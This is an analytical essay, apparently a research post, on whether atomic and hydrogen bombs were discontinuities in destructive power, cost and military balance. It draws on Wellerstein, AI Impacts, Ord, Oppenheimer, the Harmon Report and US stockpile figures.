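Wellerstein accepts that the atomic bombings continued an established policy of area bombing, the bombing of whole urban districts. But in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (2014), he argues that treating the bomb as merely a quicker fire raid understates how deadly it was. To compare the two weapons on one target, he estimated what Little Boy would have done to Tokyo.

The method needs only a population map and the record of who died at Hiroshima. Wellerstein took a map of Tokyo's population density in 1940 and drew circles around an imagined ground zero, the point directly below the explosion. The circles were 100 metres apart out to 2 kilometres, and 500 metres apart from there to 4.5 kilometres. Counting the pixels of each density gave the number of people at each distance, and an American army chart gave the share of people killed at that distance in Hiroshima.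 If ring i holds $P_i$ people and the bomb kills a share $f_i$ of them, then

$$\text{deaths} = \sum_i P_i f_i$$

An atomic bomb over Honjo, near the centre of the fire raid, would have killed an estimated 213,000 to 344,000 people. One kilometre north-west, over the more crowded district of Asakusa, it would have killed 267,000 to 381,000. The bomb would have destroyed about 5 square miles, a third of the area the fire raid destroyed, but killed two to four times as many people.

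The estimate may be somewhat high because, by Wellerstein's figures, Tokyo's population fell from around 7 million when the map was made to some 5 million at the time of the raid. If every district had lost the same share of its people, the estimate would fall to about 150,000 to 270,000 deaths, or 1.5 to 2.7 times the usual figure of 100,000 for the fire raid. A cruder calculation gives a similar result of about 210,000 to 260,000 deaths. It assumes that the bomb would have killed 43 percent of the people across 4.7 square miles, as at Hiroshima, and that each square mile held between 103,000 and 130,000 people.

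Wellerstein did not allow for differences in buildings, the time of day or the chance of a firestorm. A reader added that people in Tokyo in March wore far more clothing than people in Hiroshima in August, so the flash would have fatally burned fewer of them. These factors are unlikely to reverse the result unless the fire raid actually killed 200,000 people.

Wellerstein's lowest estimate of injuries from the atomic bomb is 442,000, more than four times the 102,000 listed for Tokyo in the Survey's table. Yet he also expected the bomb to injure no more people than the raid had. That would be consistent with Ord's figure of about a million injured in the raid, but this looks like the number of people who lost their homes.

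The strongest objection to the equivalence argument is that the Tokyo raid was unusually deadly. It was the first massed, low-level incendiary attack at night, and it hit the most crowded city in Japan. Later raids still destroyed large areas but killed comparatively few people. One attack destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, in under an hour and killed fewer than 5,000 people. At the fire raids' average of 1,000 deaths per square mile, burning the area of Hiroshima that the atomic bomb destroyed would also have killed about 5,000.

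A commenter signing as "Ward", almost certainly Wilson, replied beneath the post. He wrote that later fire raids killed fewer people because most cities had cut wide firebreaks, which gave people a way out, and because American aircraft had dropped hundreds of thousands of leaflets naming the next targets. He also denied that killing many civilians makes a weapon more effective. He called mass civilian deaths the second greatest drawback of nuclear weapons, after radiation, and said that officers had quietly come to see the weapons as clumsy.

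The Survey supports him on the firebreaks. The Japanese tore down 615,000 buildings to make them, and the cleared strips rarely stopped a fire but did serve as escape routes. This helps explain the difference between the weapons but doesn't remove it. Hiroshima also had firebreaks, as well as seven river channels, and they were of little use against a flash and a blast that arrived within seconds. On the morning of the attack, nearly all the city's schoolchildren were working outdoors, many of them clearing buildings to make more firebreaks.

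Wilson's point about military usefulness is stronger. Hiroshima's large factories stood on the outskirts, and 94 percent of their workers were unhurt. Plants that produced nearly three quarters of the city's industrial output could have resumed normal operation within a month. Trains were passing through the city after two days. At Nagasaki, however, the bomb exploded near an arms plant and a steelworks and destroyed well over half the value of each, so the military result depended heavily on where the bomb fell.

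### One aircraft and almost no warning

The largest change was in the number of bombers needed to destroy a city. Per bomber, the Hiroshima attack destroyed about 80 times as much ground as the Tokyo raid and about 450 times as much as an average raid. It killed about 250 times as many people per bomber as the Tokyo raid and about 7,000 times as many as an average raid. Two or three other aircraft accompanied the bomber or scouted the weather, and counting them divides these ratios by three or four. How much money the smaller force saved depends on what the bomb cost.

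The shift to a single aircraft also explains much of the death rate. People could hear hundreds of B-29s coming, and during a raid that lasted hours many could reach a shelter or run. At Hiroshima the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes before the bomb exploded, and people had learned to ignore small groups of aircraft, according to *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. At Nagasaki the raid signal sounded at 11:09, seven minutes after the bomb exploded.

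Some of that deadliness came from surprise, so a later attack might have killed fewer people. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for roughly 100,000 people, but only about 400 were inside. All of those away from the entrances survived, even in tunnels almost directly under the explosion. An earlier alarm would have saved many lives, but nobody on the ground could tell an atomic attack from a routine flight. By the summer of 1945, one or two B-29s often flew over Japanese cities to photograph them or check the weather.

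## Were the first atomic bombs cheaper than ordinary bombs?

In 1946, one more atomic bomb probably cost somewhat more than TNT with the same energy. But the atomic bomb was probably much cheaper if the comparison includes the aircraft needed to carry that much TNT to a target. Recent writers have mostly compared the explosives alone, while people in 1945 mostly included the aircraft, which explains much of their disagreement.

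Cost matters because, as AI Impacts points out, some theories of gradual progress predict smooth improvement in value for money much more strongly than in energy per kilogram. The argument is roughly that if a product suddenly gives buyers a hundred times as much for their money, a version fifty times worse would already have been a bargain, so somebody should have been selling it earlier. That doesn't apply to a product that is a hundred times stronger and costs a hundred times as much. A bomb with thousands of times the energy per kilogram but no more energy per dollar would therefore be much weaker evidence against these theories.

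### Dollars per ton of TNT

AI Impacts compares the cost of explosive energy in 2014 dollars. It takes its price for TNT from a speaker at a congressional hearing, who put it at 44 cents a pound, or about $5.20 in 2014 dollars. For the atomic bomb, it uses both the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist, and the average cost, which also includes a share of the cost of the factories and development. It assumes a yield of 20 kilotons for each of the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of the 1946 Bikini tests.

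| Explosive | Arithmetic | 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, a cheap ingredient of many wartime bombs | $1.18 a pound × 2,000 pounds ÷ 0.42 for its lower strength | 5,600 |
| TNT | $5.20 a pound × 2,000 pounds | 10,400 (listed as 10,500) |
| One more Fat Man | $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons | 16,800 |
| Nine bombs, with the whole project included | $20 billion ÷ 180,000 tons | 111,000 |
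| 3,000 weapons in an American plan of 2013 | $60 billion ÷ 150 million tons | 400 |

On these figures, an additional Fat Man cost about 1.6 times as much as the same energy in TNT, and the average bomb cost almost eleven times as much. The modern weapons are far cheaper than either, although some of them may be refurbished old ones. If the cost per ton fell steadily from $16,800 to $400, it halved about every twelve years, which would be ordinary progress, but two data points can't show that the fall was steady.

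### The pilot's price

The $335 million is a pilot's estimate of about $25 million, converted to 2014 dollars by AI Impacts, which labels it an anecdote. Just before take-off for the Nagasaki attack, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Sweeney, whether he knew what his bomb cost. Sweeney said about $25 million, and Purnell told him to make sure they got their money's worth. A pilot isn't the best source for this figure, and it is unclear from the story whether Sweeney meant the marginal cost or the average cost, or was repeating a rumour.

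Ord's estimate for the uranium bomb is much higher. Running the uranium plants cost $291 million up to the end of 1945. By then they had produced enough uranium for roughly three Little Boys, which works out to about $97 million each. In 2014 dollars, that is about $87,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, five times the AI Impacts figure for Fat Man. This probably overstates the marginal cost, since it presumably includes months when the plants were starting up and producing little.

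Plutonium bombs were cheaper than uranium bombs. Ord estimates that the United States spent about three times as much on the uranium bomb as on the plutonium bomb and got fewer bombs for it. An estimate from just after the war put the running costs of the Hanford plutonium works at $3.5 million a month, and Ord gives an expected output of 10 to 12 Fat Man bombs a year. At that rate, the plutonium for each bomb would have cost about $4 million, or about $2,700 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, a quarter of the price of TNT. This estimate excludes the cost of the weapon laboratory and the rest of the bomb, but it shows how unreliable the $25 million figure is. Whether an additional bomb cost more or less than the equivalent amount of TNT depends on which of these prices is most accurate.

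AI Impacts dates its price for TNT to 1920, but its footnote cites a hearing on a bill of 1918. American prices rose by about a third between those years, so converting from 1918 dollars gives nearly $14,000 a ton, slightly below Fat Man's cost per ton. A price from the First World War is also a poor guide to prices in the Second. The figure excludes the casing, the fuse and the work of filling the bomb, so AI Impacts warns that it may be a very substantial underestimate of what conventional bombs cost.

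The average of $111,000 per ton seems to use the wrong year's dollars. AI Impacts takes its $20 billion total from the Brookings Institution and treats it as 2014 dollars, but Brookings's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives costs in 1996 dollars, and its average of $5 billion for each of the four devices built in 1945 adds up to the same $20 billion. AI Impacts also quotes a total of $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which gives an average of $144,000 per ton.

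Either average depends mainly on when one stops counting bombs. If F is the fixed cost of the project, n the number of bombs, Y the yield of each and m the marginal cost per ton, then

$$\text{average cost per ton} = \frac{F}{nY} + m$$

If the fixed cost was $23 billion (the $26 billion total less nine bombs at $335 million each), the average cost per ton of TNT equivalent was $144,000 for nine bombs and would have been about $28,000 for a hundred.

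Ord concludes that the atomic bomb was a discontinuity in explosive power per kilogram but not per dollar. Even excluding development costs, Ord thinks an additional Fat Man probably cost more than TNT with the same energy. This conclusion relies on an earlier version of the AI Impacts comparison, but it is firmer than that comparison supports. AI Impacts concludes only that it is unclear whether the bomb brought any progress in cost, and it has no long series of explosive prices against which to measure a jump. Ord adds in a footnote that including delivery costs might make the atomic bomb cheaper, but had no good figures for the size of the effect.

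### Ten dollars a pound

In December 1945 Oppenheimer told a Senate committee that the United States had spent $10 for each pound of explosive it delivered on the enemy during the war (testimony reprinted in Ptak 2019). He didn't know whether the number was reliable but thought it "surely not a crazy one", and believed that Army Ordnance used it.

At $10 a pound, dropping a ton of TNT cost $20,000, or about $268,000 in 2014 money. That is 26 times the AI Impacts price for TNT, so the explosive would have made up only about 4 percent of the total. Delivering 20,000 tons of TNT by ordinary bomber would have cost $400 million in 1945 money. A Fat Man at Sweeney's price cost a sixteenth of that. Delivering it added little, since a B-29 carrying ten tons cost $200,000 to send at $10 a pound, and four such flights cost less than $1 million. But refitting the bombers and training their crews cost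 $76 million, by Ord's figures. Even with the whole Manhattan Project included, the average cost comes to about half that of delivered TNT.

Oppenheimer claimed a larger advantage. He took one atomic bomb as effectively equivalent to 10,000 tons, which would cost $200 million to deliver by ordinary means, and said that the atomic bomb and its delivery would cost less "by an enormous factor". He put the factor at more than 100 for the same tonnage and between 10 and 100 for the same area destroyed. He would not give the price of a bomb, partly because he didn't know it and partly because it was secret.

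In *Atomic Weapons*, a lecture given the month before, Oppenheimer (1946) noted that people knew the project had cost $2 billion and had dropped two bombs, so they naturally thought the bombs very expensive. He argued that for any serious programme of atomic armament, this estimate was too high by a factor of about a thousand. That would reduce the cost from $1 billion a bomb to about $1 million.

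With that price, it is possible to get from the AI Impacts result to Oppenheimer's in three steps:

| Comparison | Cost of ordinary bombs divided by cost of the atomic bomb |
|---|---|
| Same energy, TNT at its purchase price, Fat Man at $25 million | 0.6 |
| Same energy, TNT delivered at $10 a pound | 16 |
| Same energy, with atomic bombs mass-produced at $1 million | 400 |
| Same physical damage, with atomic bombs at $1 million | 32 |

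The last row uses the Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate that 1,600 tons of ordinary bombs could have matched the physical damage at Hiroshima. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy, so using this estimate makes the atomic bomb compare less favorably on cost. Oppenheimer halved the tonnage to allow for the same effect, which was a rather small correction, but his range of 10 to 100 still holds with the larger one.

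If each bomb cost the higher price of $25 million, most of the cost advantage disappears, because matching the damage at Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have cost only 1.3 times as much. Oppenheimer was describing what bombs would cost in a large programme, which the United States did not yet have. If, for illustration, delivered explosive had been getting 2 percent cheaper a year, a sixteenfold fall in cost would equal about 137 years of progress, a large discontinuity by the AI Impacts standard, while a fall by a factor of 1.3 would equal 13 years.

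### Square miles and deaths

Like Oppenheimer, William Shockley thought atomic destruction was cheap. Shockley, who later co-invented the transistor, wrote a five-page paper on the subject towards the end of 1945. According to Ptak (2008), the paper extended Shockley's work for the Secretary of War on how many casualties would lead Japan to surrender, and concluded that destroying a square mile with atomic bombs cost about a hundredth as much as with conventional ones.

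General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the Army Air Forces, addressed the question in *One World or None* (1946), a book of essays by scientists and military men. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, he thought that B-29s supplied with atomic bombs from the start could have done in a single day everything they did in Japan, using $200 million worth of bombs. In an earlier official report, he had treated atomic bombs as so expensive that nearly every one had to reach its target.

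The Survey's averages give a rough check on Arnold's claim. The 93 raids it covered destroyed about 170 square miles with about 105,000 tons of bombs. At $10 a pound, those raids cost $2.1 billion, so Arnold's atomic campaign would have cost about a tenth as much. If each atomic bomb had destroyed as large an area as the one at Hiroshima, destroying the same 170 square miles would have taken about 36 bombs at $5.6 million each. Arnold evidently assumed a price well below Sweeney's, though not as low as Oppenheimer's.

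The table below uses the same method to calculate the cost of individual attacks. For the Tokyo fire raid, it takes the figures of 1,665 tons of bombs and roughly 100,000 deaths from Ralph's *Improvised Destruction* (2023). For Hiroshima, it assumes 75,000 deaths and adds $0.8 million for four aircraft. The areas destroyed come from the Survey. All amounts are in 1945 dollars.

| Attack | Total cost | Cost per square mile | Cost per death |
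|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo fire raid | $33 million | $2.1 million | $330 |
| Average of 93 raids | $23 million | $12.5 million | $12,000 |
| Hiroshima, with the bomb at $1 million | $1.8 million | $0.4 million | $24 |
| Hiroshima, with the bomb at $25 million | $26 million | $5.5 million | $340 |
| Hiroshima, with the bomb at $97 million | $98 million | $21 million | $1,300 |
| Hiroshima, with a ninth of the whole project | $212 million | $45 million | $2,800 |

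Ordinary raids varied so much that the comparison depends about as much on which raid is chosen as on the price of the atomic bomb. Per unit of area destroyed, a $25 million bomb cost less than half as much as an average raid but more than twice as much as the Tokyo raid. Its cost per death was about the same as the Tokyo raid's and about one thirty-fifth of the average raid's. Only the mass-produced bomb is cheaper than every ordinary raid on both measures. The Tokyo raid may also have cost less than $10 a pound, because that price is presumably an average for the whole air war, including years of heavy losses over Germany.

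*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post by Christiano, compares costs per death. It gives £5,000 per death for firebombing, citing a linked thesis without naming its author or title. The use of pounds suggests that the thesis was about British bombing, probably of Germany. Christiano converts the figure to $10,000, with a question mark, but if the thesis used wartime pounds, it should be $20,000, because the exchange rate was then four dollars to the pound. The average American raid on Japan cost about $12,000 per death, which at least suggests that the order of magnitude is right.

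Christiano then assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. At $10,000 per death, killing that many people by firebombing would have cost $1 billion, so two atomic bombs would kill as many people as firebombing could for the cost of the entire Manhattan Project. Christiano therefore considers the bombs produced in the war competitive with firebombing, even with all development costs included.

Christiano thinks that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred atomic bombs, they were ten times cheaper than firebombing. The assumptions support this. A hundred bombs at $25 million each, plus $1.8 billion for the wartime project, comes to $4.3 billion, or $43 million per bomb. If each bomb killed 100,000 people, that is $430 per death, 23 times cheaper than firebombing at $10,000 per death. If each killed only 50,000, it is still about 12 times cheaper. But the calculation again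 depends on Sweeney's $25 million, and it assumes that every bomb would reach a crowded city whose people were as unprepared as those in Hiroshima. If half the bombers had been shot down on the way, the cost per death would have doubled, even without counting the lost aircraft.

### McMahon's three cents

In September 1951 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told the Senate that atomic firepower was "hundreds of times cheaper, dollar for dollar" than conventional explosives. He said atomic weapons had taken only three cents of every dollar of military spending since 1945. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study of the cost of American nuclear weapons led by Stephen Schwartz of Brookings, treats this accounting as unreliable. According to Physics Today's *The Price of Victory in Cold War Is $5.8 Trillion*, McMahon counted only the budget of the Atomic Energy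 Commission, which made the bombs, and left out the Pentagon's research and the cost of building and running the bombers. A month after the speech, a defence official admitted that nobody had an itemised record of what the programme cost.

The omission was large. The study estimates that designing and making warheads took only 7 percent of American spending on nuclear arms, while the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them took 56 percent. But ordinary bombs need bombers too, and many more of them for the same target, so including delivery costs for both would probably favor the atomic bomb in a comparison of single attacks. The criticism is stronger against the idea that atomic weapons saved money, since the United States went on to build more than 70,000 of them, partly because they seemed cheap.

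Schwartz traces the belief in cheap nuclear weapons to energy density. People reasoned that ten pounds of high explosive might kill or injure 100 people and ten pounds of plutonium 100,000. That compares equal weights, but a pound of plutonium cost vastly more than a pound of TNT. McMahon's speech also includes a more modest estimate, that the money needed to destroy one war plant with TNT could destroy a dozen with atomic bombs. A factor of twelve is far smaller than a factor of hundreds, and the difference is about what one would expect between comparing energy and comparing damage.

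The doubts in *Atomic Audit* are about how to count the costs of a whole arsenal, so they are hardly evidence of what a bomb cost in 1945. AI Impacts nevertheless takes them as weak evidence that nuclear weapons were neither radically cheaper nor radically more expensive than other weapons.

### A mission and a campaign

One reader of Christiano's post rejected the whole approach because dollars and TNT equivalents "give the illusion that these things are fungible", or interchangeable. Ordinary bombing delivered more destructive power than the atomic attacks, but over entire campaigns, while each atomic attack took a single mission. The reader proposed measuring the time needed per target instead of the cost per ton. Brodie (1946) had argued similarly in *Implications for Military Policy* that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively, and that the essential change was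 that the atomic bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time".

The objection is right that spending more could not have made one weapon a substitute for the other. No amount of money spent on TNT would have destroyed Hiroshima in a few seconds. The Americans also could not have bought more atomic bombs that August, because the plants could produce uranium and plutonium only so fast. The objection applies most strongly to comparisons that use the price of TNT in a warehouse. Oppenheimer's $10 a pound includes the cost of delivering the explosive to the target, but not the value of surprise or speed.

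However, the first atomic bombs weren't clearly faster per target either, since ordinary bombers were already attacking a Japanese city every other day. The output expected just after the war was about six Little Boys and 10 to 12 Fat Mans a year, or one atomic bomb every three weeks. At that rate, destroying a country's cities would have taken longer with atomic bombs than with ordinary ones, even though an atomic bomb could destroy a single city much faster. Arnold's one-day campaign would have needed about two years of production.

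Cost remains a reasonable measure for testing gradualism, because the theory is about what buyers get for what they give up. But the buyer in 1945 was a government that wanted to end a war quickly. Ending it nine days sooner would have saved as much as the entire atomic programme cost, regardless of the price of TNT.

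## How soon did the bomb change the balance of military power?

Atomic weapons surpassed conventional bombing in destructive capacity three or four years after Hiroshima, and they could threaten a large country with destruction after about ten. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb after only four years, so much of the effect on the balance of power came after the American monopoly had ended.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano roughly estimates that building the bomb takes about four years and overtaking conventional explosives by a wide margin takes about four more. Christiano guesses that a country four years ahead of its rivals would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on all of them, but that a two-year lead probably wouldn't be enough. Christiano asked readers who knew the history better to correct these estimates, and several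 offered corrections.

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American lead therefore lasted four years and six weeks, almost exactly the length Christiano had in mind. In that time the Americans never dictated terms to the Soviet Union. Either the lead wasn't decisive, or the Americans chose not to use a decisive advantage.

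### Thirteen bombs in 1947

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the area the stockpile could have destroyed, as a multiple of the area destroyed at Hiroshima. It assumes that every bomb had the average yield and that the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of yield.

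| Year | Bombs | Total yield, in kilotons | Average yield, in kilotons | Area, in Hiroshimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 20 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 20 | 16 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 | 70 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 25 | 240 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 32 | 490 |

Some unofficial counts are higher. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 32 bombs for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 369 for 1950, and the NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* has the same numbers. These are more than twice the official count for 1948 but only about a quarter higher for 1950.

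The 93 conventional raids on Japan that the Strategic Bombing Survey averaged together destroyed about 170 square miles, or 36 times the area destroyed at Hiroshima. On paper, the American nuclear stockpile could destroy more than that in 1948 and more than six times as much in 1949. This fits Christiano's estimate that nuclear weapons took four years to overtake conventional explosives.

The American arsenal was very small for most of the monopoly, as readers said in their replies to Christiano, though some of their figures are a year or two out. One reader, citing the author Eric Schlosser, wrote that the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, which matches the official count for 1947. Another wrote that the country couldn't mass-produce bombs until after 1950, but according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, production of the first mass-produced bomb began in March 1949, and the Department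 of Energy lists 123 bombs built that year.

The bomb was also hard to use. As late as 1947 the United States had no assembled atomic bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, had custody of the unassembled weapons and would have assembled them and handed them over in an emergency. The Air Force had few aircraft that could carry them and few trained crews. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), puts the number of suitable bombers at 35 in the spring of 1948 and 264 in the summer of 1950. The B-29s that Truman sent to Europe in July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, couldn't carry atomic bombs.

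Rosenberg also describes a plan from 1948 to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities in thirty days. The country had nowhere near 133 bombs that year. Even with enough bombs, 35 aircraft would have had to fly about four missions each. If Soviet defences had shot down a share q of the bombers on the way to their targets each time, the number of bombs delivered in four missions would have been

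$$35 \times \left[(1-q) + (1-q)^2 + (1-q)^3 + (1-q)^4\right]$$

That is 140 bombs with no losses, 108 if a tenth of the bombers went down on each mission, 72 if a quarter did and 33 if half did. Nobody knows what the loss rate would have been, but the B-29 was slower than the new jet fighters. American planners hoped to swamp the defences by striking as many targets as possible at once, but that required a much larger fleet than they had in 1948.

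### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked what such an attack would achieve. Six officers from the Air Force, Army and Navy, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, reported on 12 May 1949, less than four months before the Soviet test. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), examined the attack on seventy cities that would open a war plan called TROJAN.

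They estimated that the bombs could kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in those cities and injure another 4 million. That is at most about 20,000 deaths for each of the 133 bombs, roughly a quarter of the toll at Hiroshima. Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, and oil refining would be hit badly.

Harmon and colleagues did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would convince most Soviet people that their government's propaganda about the West was true and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired", though it would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short.

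These conclusions assume that every bomb reached its target, the best case for the attackers, because the committee was told to leave the chances of delivery to a separate study. The report's forecast of Soviet morale is less certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted most of the report but called that part informed opinion on a controversial matter.

The report still recommended preparing to deliver as many atomic bombs as possible. It described atomic bombing as the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war effort. The officers expected an early attack to save many Allied lives in the campaigns that followed. They thought the bomb would be a great help in winning a long war, but not that it would remove the need to fight one.

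According to the historian Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, an American war plan approved in December 1949 assumed that the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe. Under the plan, they would try to keep Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. Holloway thinks, from fragmentary Soviet evidence, that Soviet planners expected much the same kind of war.

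### Could the Americans have used their lead?

One reader of Christiano's post thinks the lead was decisive but the United States chose not to exploit it. On this view, the stockpile figures reflect a country that had gone back to peace. If the Americans had meant to use their monopoly, they would have kept wartime production going, maintained the bombs and kept their bombers ready. The reader argues that a dozen well-maintained bombs on the capital and the main centres of war production would have been enough to make the Soviet Union surrender without destroying it, since it had relied on American supplies for much of its air power.

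The first part of this argument is right about 1947 but not about 1948. Just after the war, the plants were expected to supply about 17 bombs a year. At that rate the United States would have had about 40 bombs by the end of 1947, three times the actual number. By the end of 1948 it would have had fewer than 60, little more than the 50 it actually had. A much larger arsenal would have required new plants or better bomb designs, and both took time. The second part conflicts with the Harmon Report, which predicted no surrender after more than ten times as many bombs. Japan surrendered after two, but it was already losing the war.

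John von Neumann, the mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. According to a remark often attributed to him, if someone proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. He believed that Soviet spies had already learned much about the bomb and that war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had its own.

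Another reader pointed out that whether von Neumann's advice was right depends on how likely the Cold War was to end in nuclear war. The advice looks sensible if the chance was 90 percent and the world was merely lucky, but mad if mutual fear made such a war very unlikely. It is weak evidence, though, that an attack would have worked. Some senior officers still thought preventive war realistic in the early 1950s, and President Eisenhower publicly rejected it in 1954 on moral and political grounds.

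The United States might also have used the threat of the bomb to stop the Soviet programme without a war. Holloway's account suggests that this would have been difficult. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. He feared that the Americans would use the bomb to put pressure on him, so he refused to compromise, beginning with the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945. The Americans also did not know how long their lead would last. The Soviet test came several years before the Central Intelligence Agency thought it probable, and expecting a longer lead would have given the United States less reason to act quickly.

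Truman was also not entirely free to act alone. Until January 1948, more than halfway through the American monopoly, a wartime agreement barred the United States and Britain from using atomic weapons without each other's consent. In the spring of 1948, Truman rejected the first atomic war plan the Joint Chiefs gave him and ordered a conventional one, though his Secretary of Defense later reversed the order.

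The monopoly is also an imperfect test of Christiano's model. If a country needs four years after its first bomb to overtake conventional explosives, a four-year lead is most valuable just after the monopoly ends. In 1949 the United States had 170 bombs, while the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its second bomb only in November and for its third at the end of December. By 1953 the United States had 1,169. The period from 1949 to about 1953 is therefore a better test, and the lead doesn't look decisive then either. American officials repeatedly studied using atomic bombs in the Korean War but found few good targets in Korea, and attacking bases or cities in China risked the larger war they wanted to avoid. The Soviet bomb was also already affecting American plans by August 1950, when the Joint Chiefs made the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs their most important target.

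One reader argued that nuclear weapons were not special in this respect, because a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided the outcome of the Second World War. That seems plausible for fighters, because a country could mass-produce a better design fairly quickly. By contrast, in the atomic bomb's first four years, the United States had a far better weapon but very few copies of it.

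### From kilotons to megatons

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite a second fuel, whose light nuclei fuse and release even more energy. The idea dated from 1942, but American officials treated it as a long-term project until the Soviet test, according to Wellerstein (2026), in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*. A small group of scientists and administrators then pushed for it to keep the United States ahead. The first full test, Mike, released about 10 megatons (equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT) on 1 November 1952. A 1954 test released 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

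This looks like a second jump as large as the first, and one of Christiano's readers called it another discontinuity. Whether it was a discontinuity depends on the measure. Fission bombs had already improved greatly by 1952. The Mark 5, which entered service that May, weighed about 1,400 kilograms and yielded up to 120 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Korzekwa writes that by 1960 some weapons had about a thousand times the energy density of the first nuclear weapon, and that the large ones yielded 25 megatons.

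| Weapon | Year | Yield | Energy relative to the same weight of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat Man | 1945 | 21 kilotons | 4,500 |
| Mark 5, a fission bomb | 1952 | 120 kilotons | 85,000 |
| Mike, a hydrogen test device | 1952 | 10 megatons | about 140,000 |
| Largest hydrogen bombs | about 1960 | 25 megatons | about 5 million |

The figure for Mike assumes a weight of 70 to 80 tonnes, including the refrigeration equipment that kept its fuel liquid. No aircraft could carry it, and per kilogram it was less than twice as powerful as the best fission bomb in the table. Mike therefore fits Korzekwa's pattern of terrible first versions much better than Little Boy does.

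From Fat Man to the Mark 5, energy per kilogram rose 19-fold in under seven years, doubling about every 1.6 years instead of every 618. The further rise to 5 million by 1960 was about 5.9 doublings. Measured against the trend since 1945, the discontinuity is

$$D = \log_2\left(\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{85{,}000}\right) \times 1.6 - 8 \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts would ignore a discontinuity that small. Energy per kilogram made one enormous jump in 1945, then rose very fast but fairly steadily for fifteen years.

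Measured by yield, however, Mike was a moderate discontinuity. It was about 83 times as powerful as the Mark 5, which had entered service six months earlier. Yield had been doubling about every 2.7 years since Fat Man, so Mike represented some 17 years of progress at once. But a trend based on two bombs is very weak, and a single more powerful fission device from before Mike would reduce the 17-year figure.

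The important change in what a war could destroy came when the United States added hydrogen bombs to its stockpile. Official figures show that this took about two years.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield, in megatons | Average yield, in kilotons | Area, in Hiroshimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 10 | 32 | 490 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 62 | 3,000 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 199 | 9,500 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1,189 | 45,000 |
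| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,099 | 330,000 |

Between 1953 and 1955 the number of bombs doubled, while their total yield rose 40-fold and the area they could destroy rose about 15-fold. Hydrogen bombs also sped up production, because each one needed less fissile material. The areas in the later rows far exceed the area of all the cities anyone could have attacked, so the rise after 1955 made less difference than it appears to.

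American estimates of deaths rose as well. In a paper for the Naval Historical Center, Rosenberg compares the Harmon Report's 2.7 million deaths with the 60 million that planners expected in the Soviet Union and its European allies under a 1955 plan. The estimate for the 1961 plan was 285 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China. The later plans covered more countries, but this explains only part of the increase. The attacks planned in 1949 would have left most Soviet industry standing, while the 1955 planners expected to destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities completely.

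Political leaders noticed the change quickly. After reading an account of the Mike test, Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in March 1954 that he had been told four or five of the new bombs would obliterate several million people in London. Days later the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would end world civilisation. Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s the leaders of all three nuclear powers considered nuclear war unacceptable and knew that the others did too.

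### Missiles and rivals

An intercontinental missile reached its target in about half an hour, and the defences of the time could not stop it, whereas a bomber took hours and might not get there. AI Impacts counts the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, among its ten large discontinuities, but they took several more years to matter much militarily. In 1959 the United States had six warheads on intercontinental missiles and 7,000 on bombers, according to the NRDC. By 1962 it had 203 intercontinental missiles and 144 submarine-launched ones, while the Soviet Union had 36 and 72. The total yield of the American stockpile had peaked around 1960, before most of the missiles arrived.

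Ord lists the years in which the first five nuclear powers obtained each kind of weapon:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

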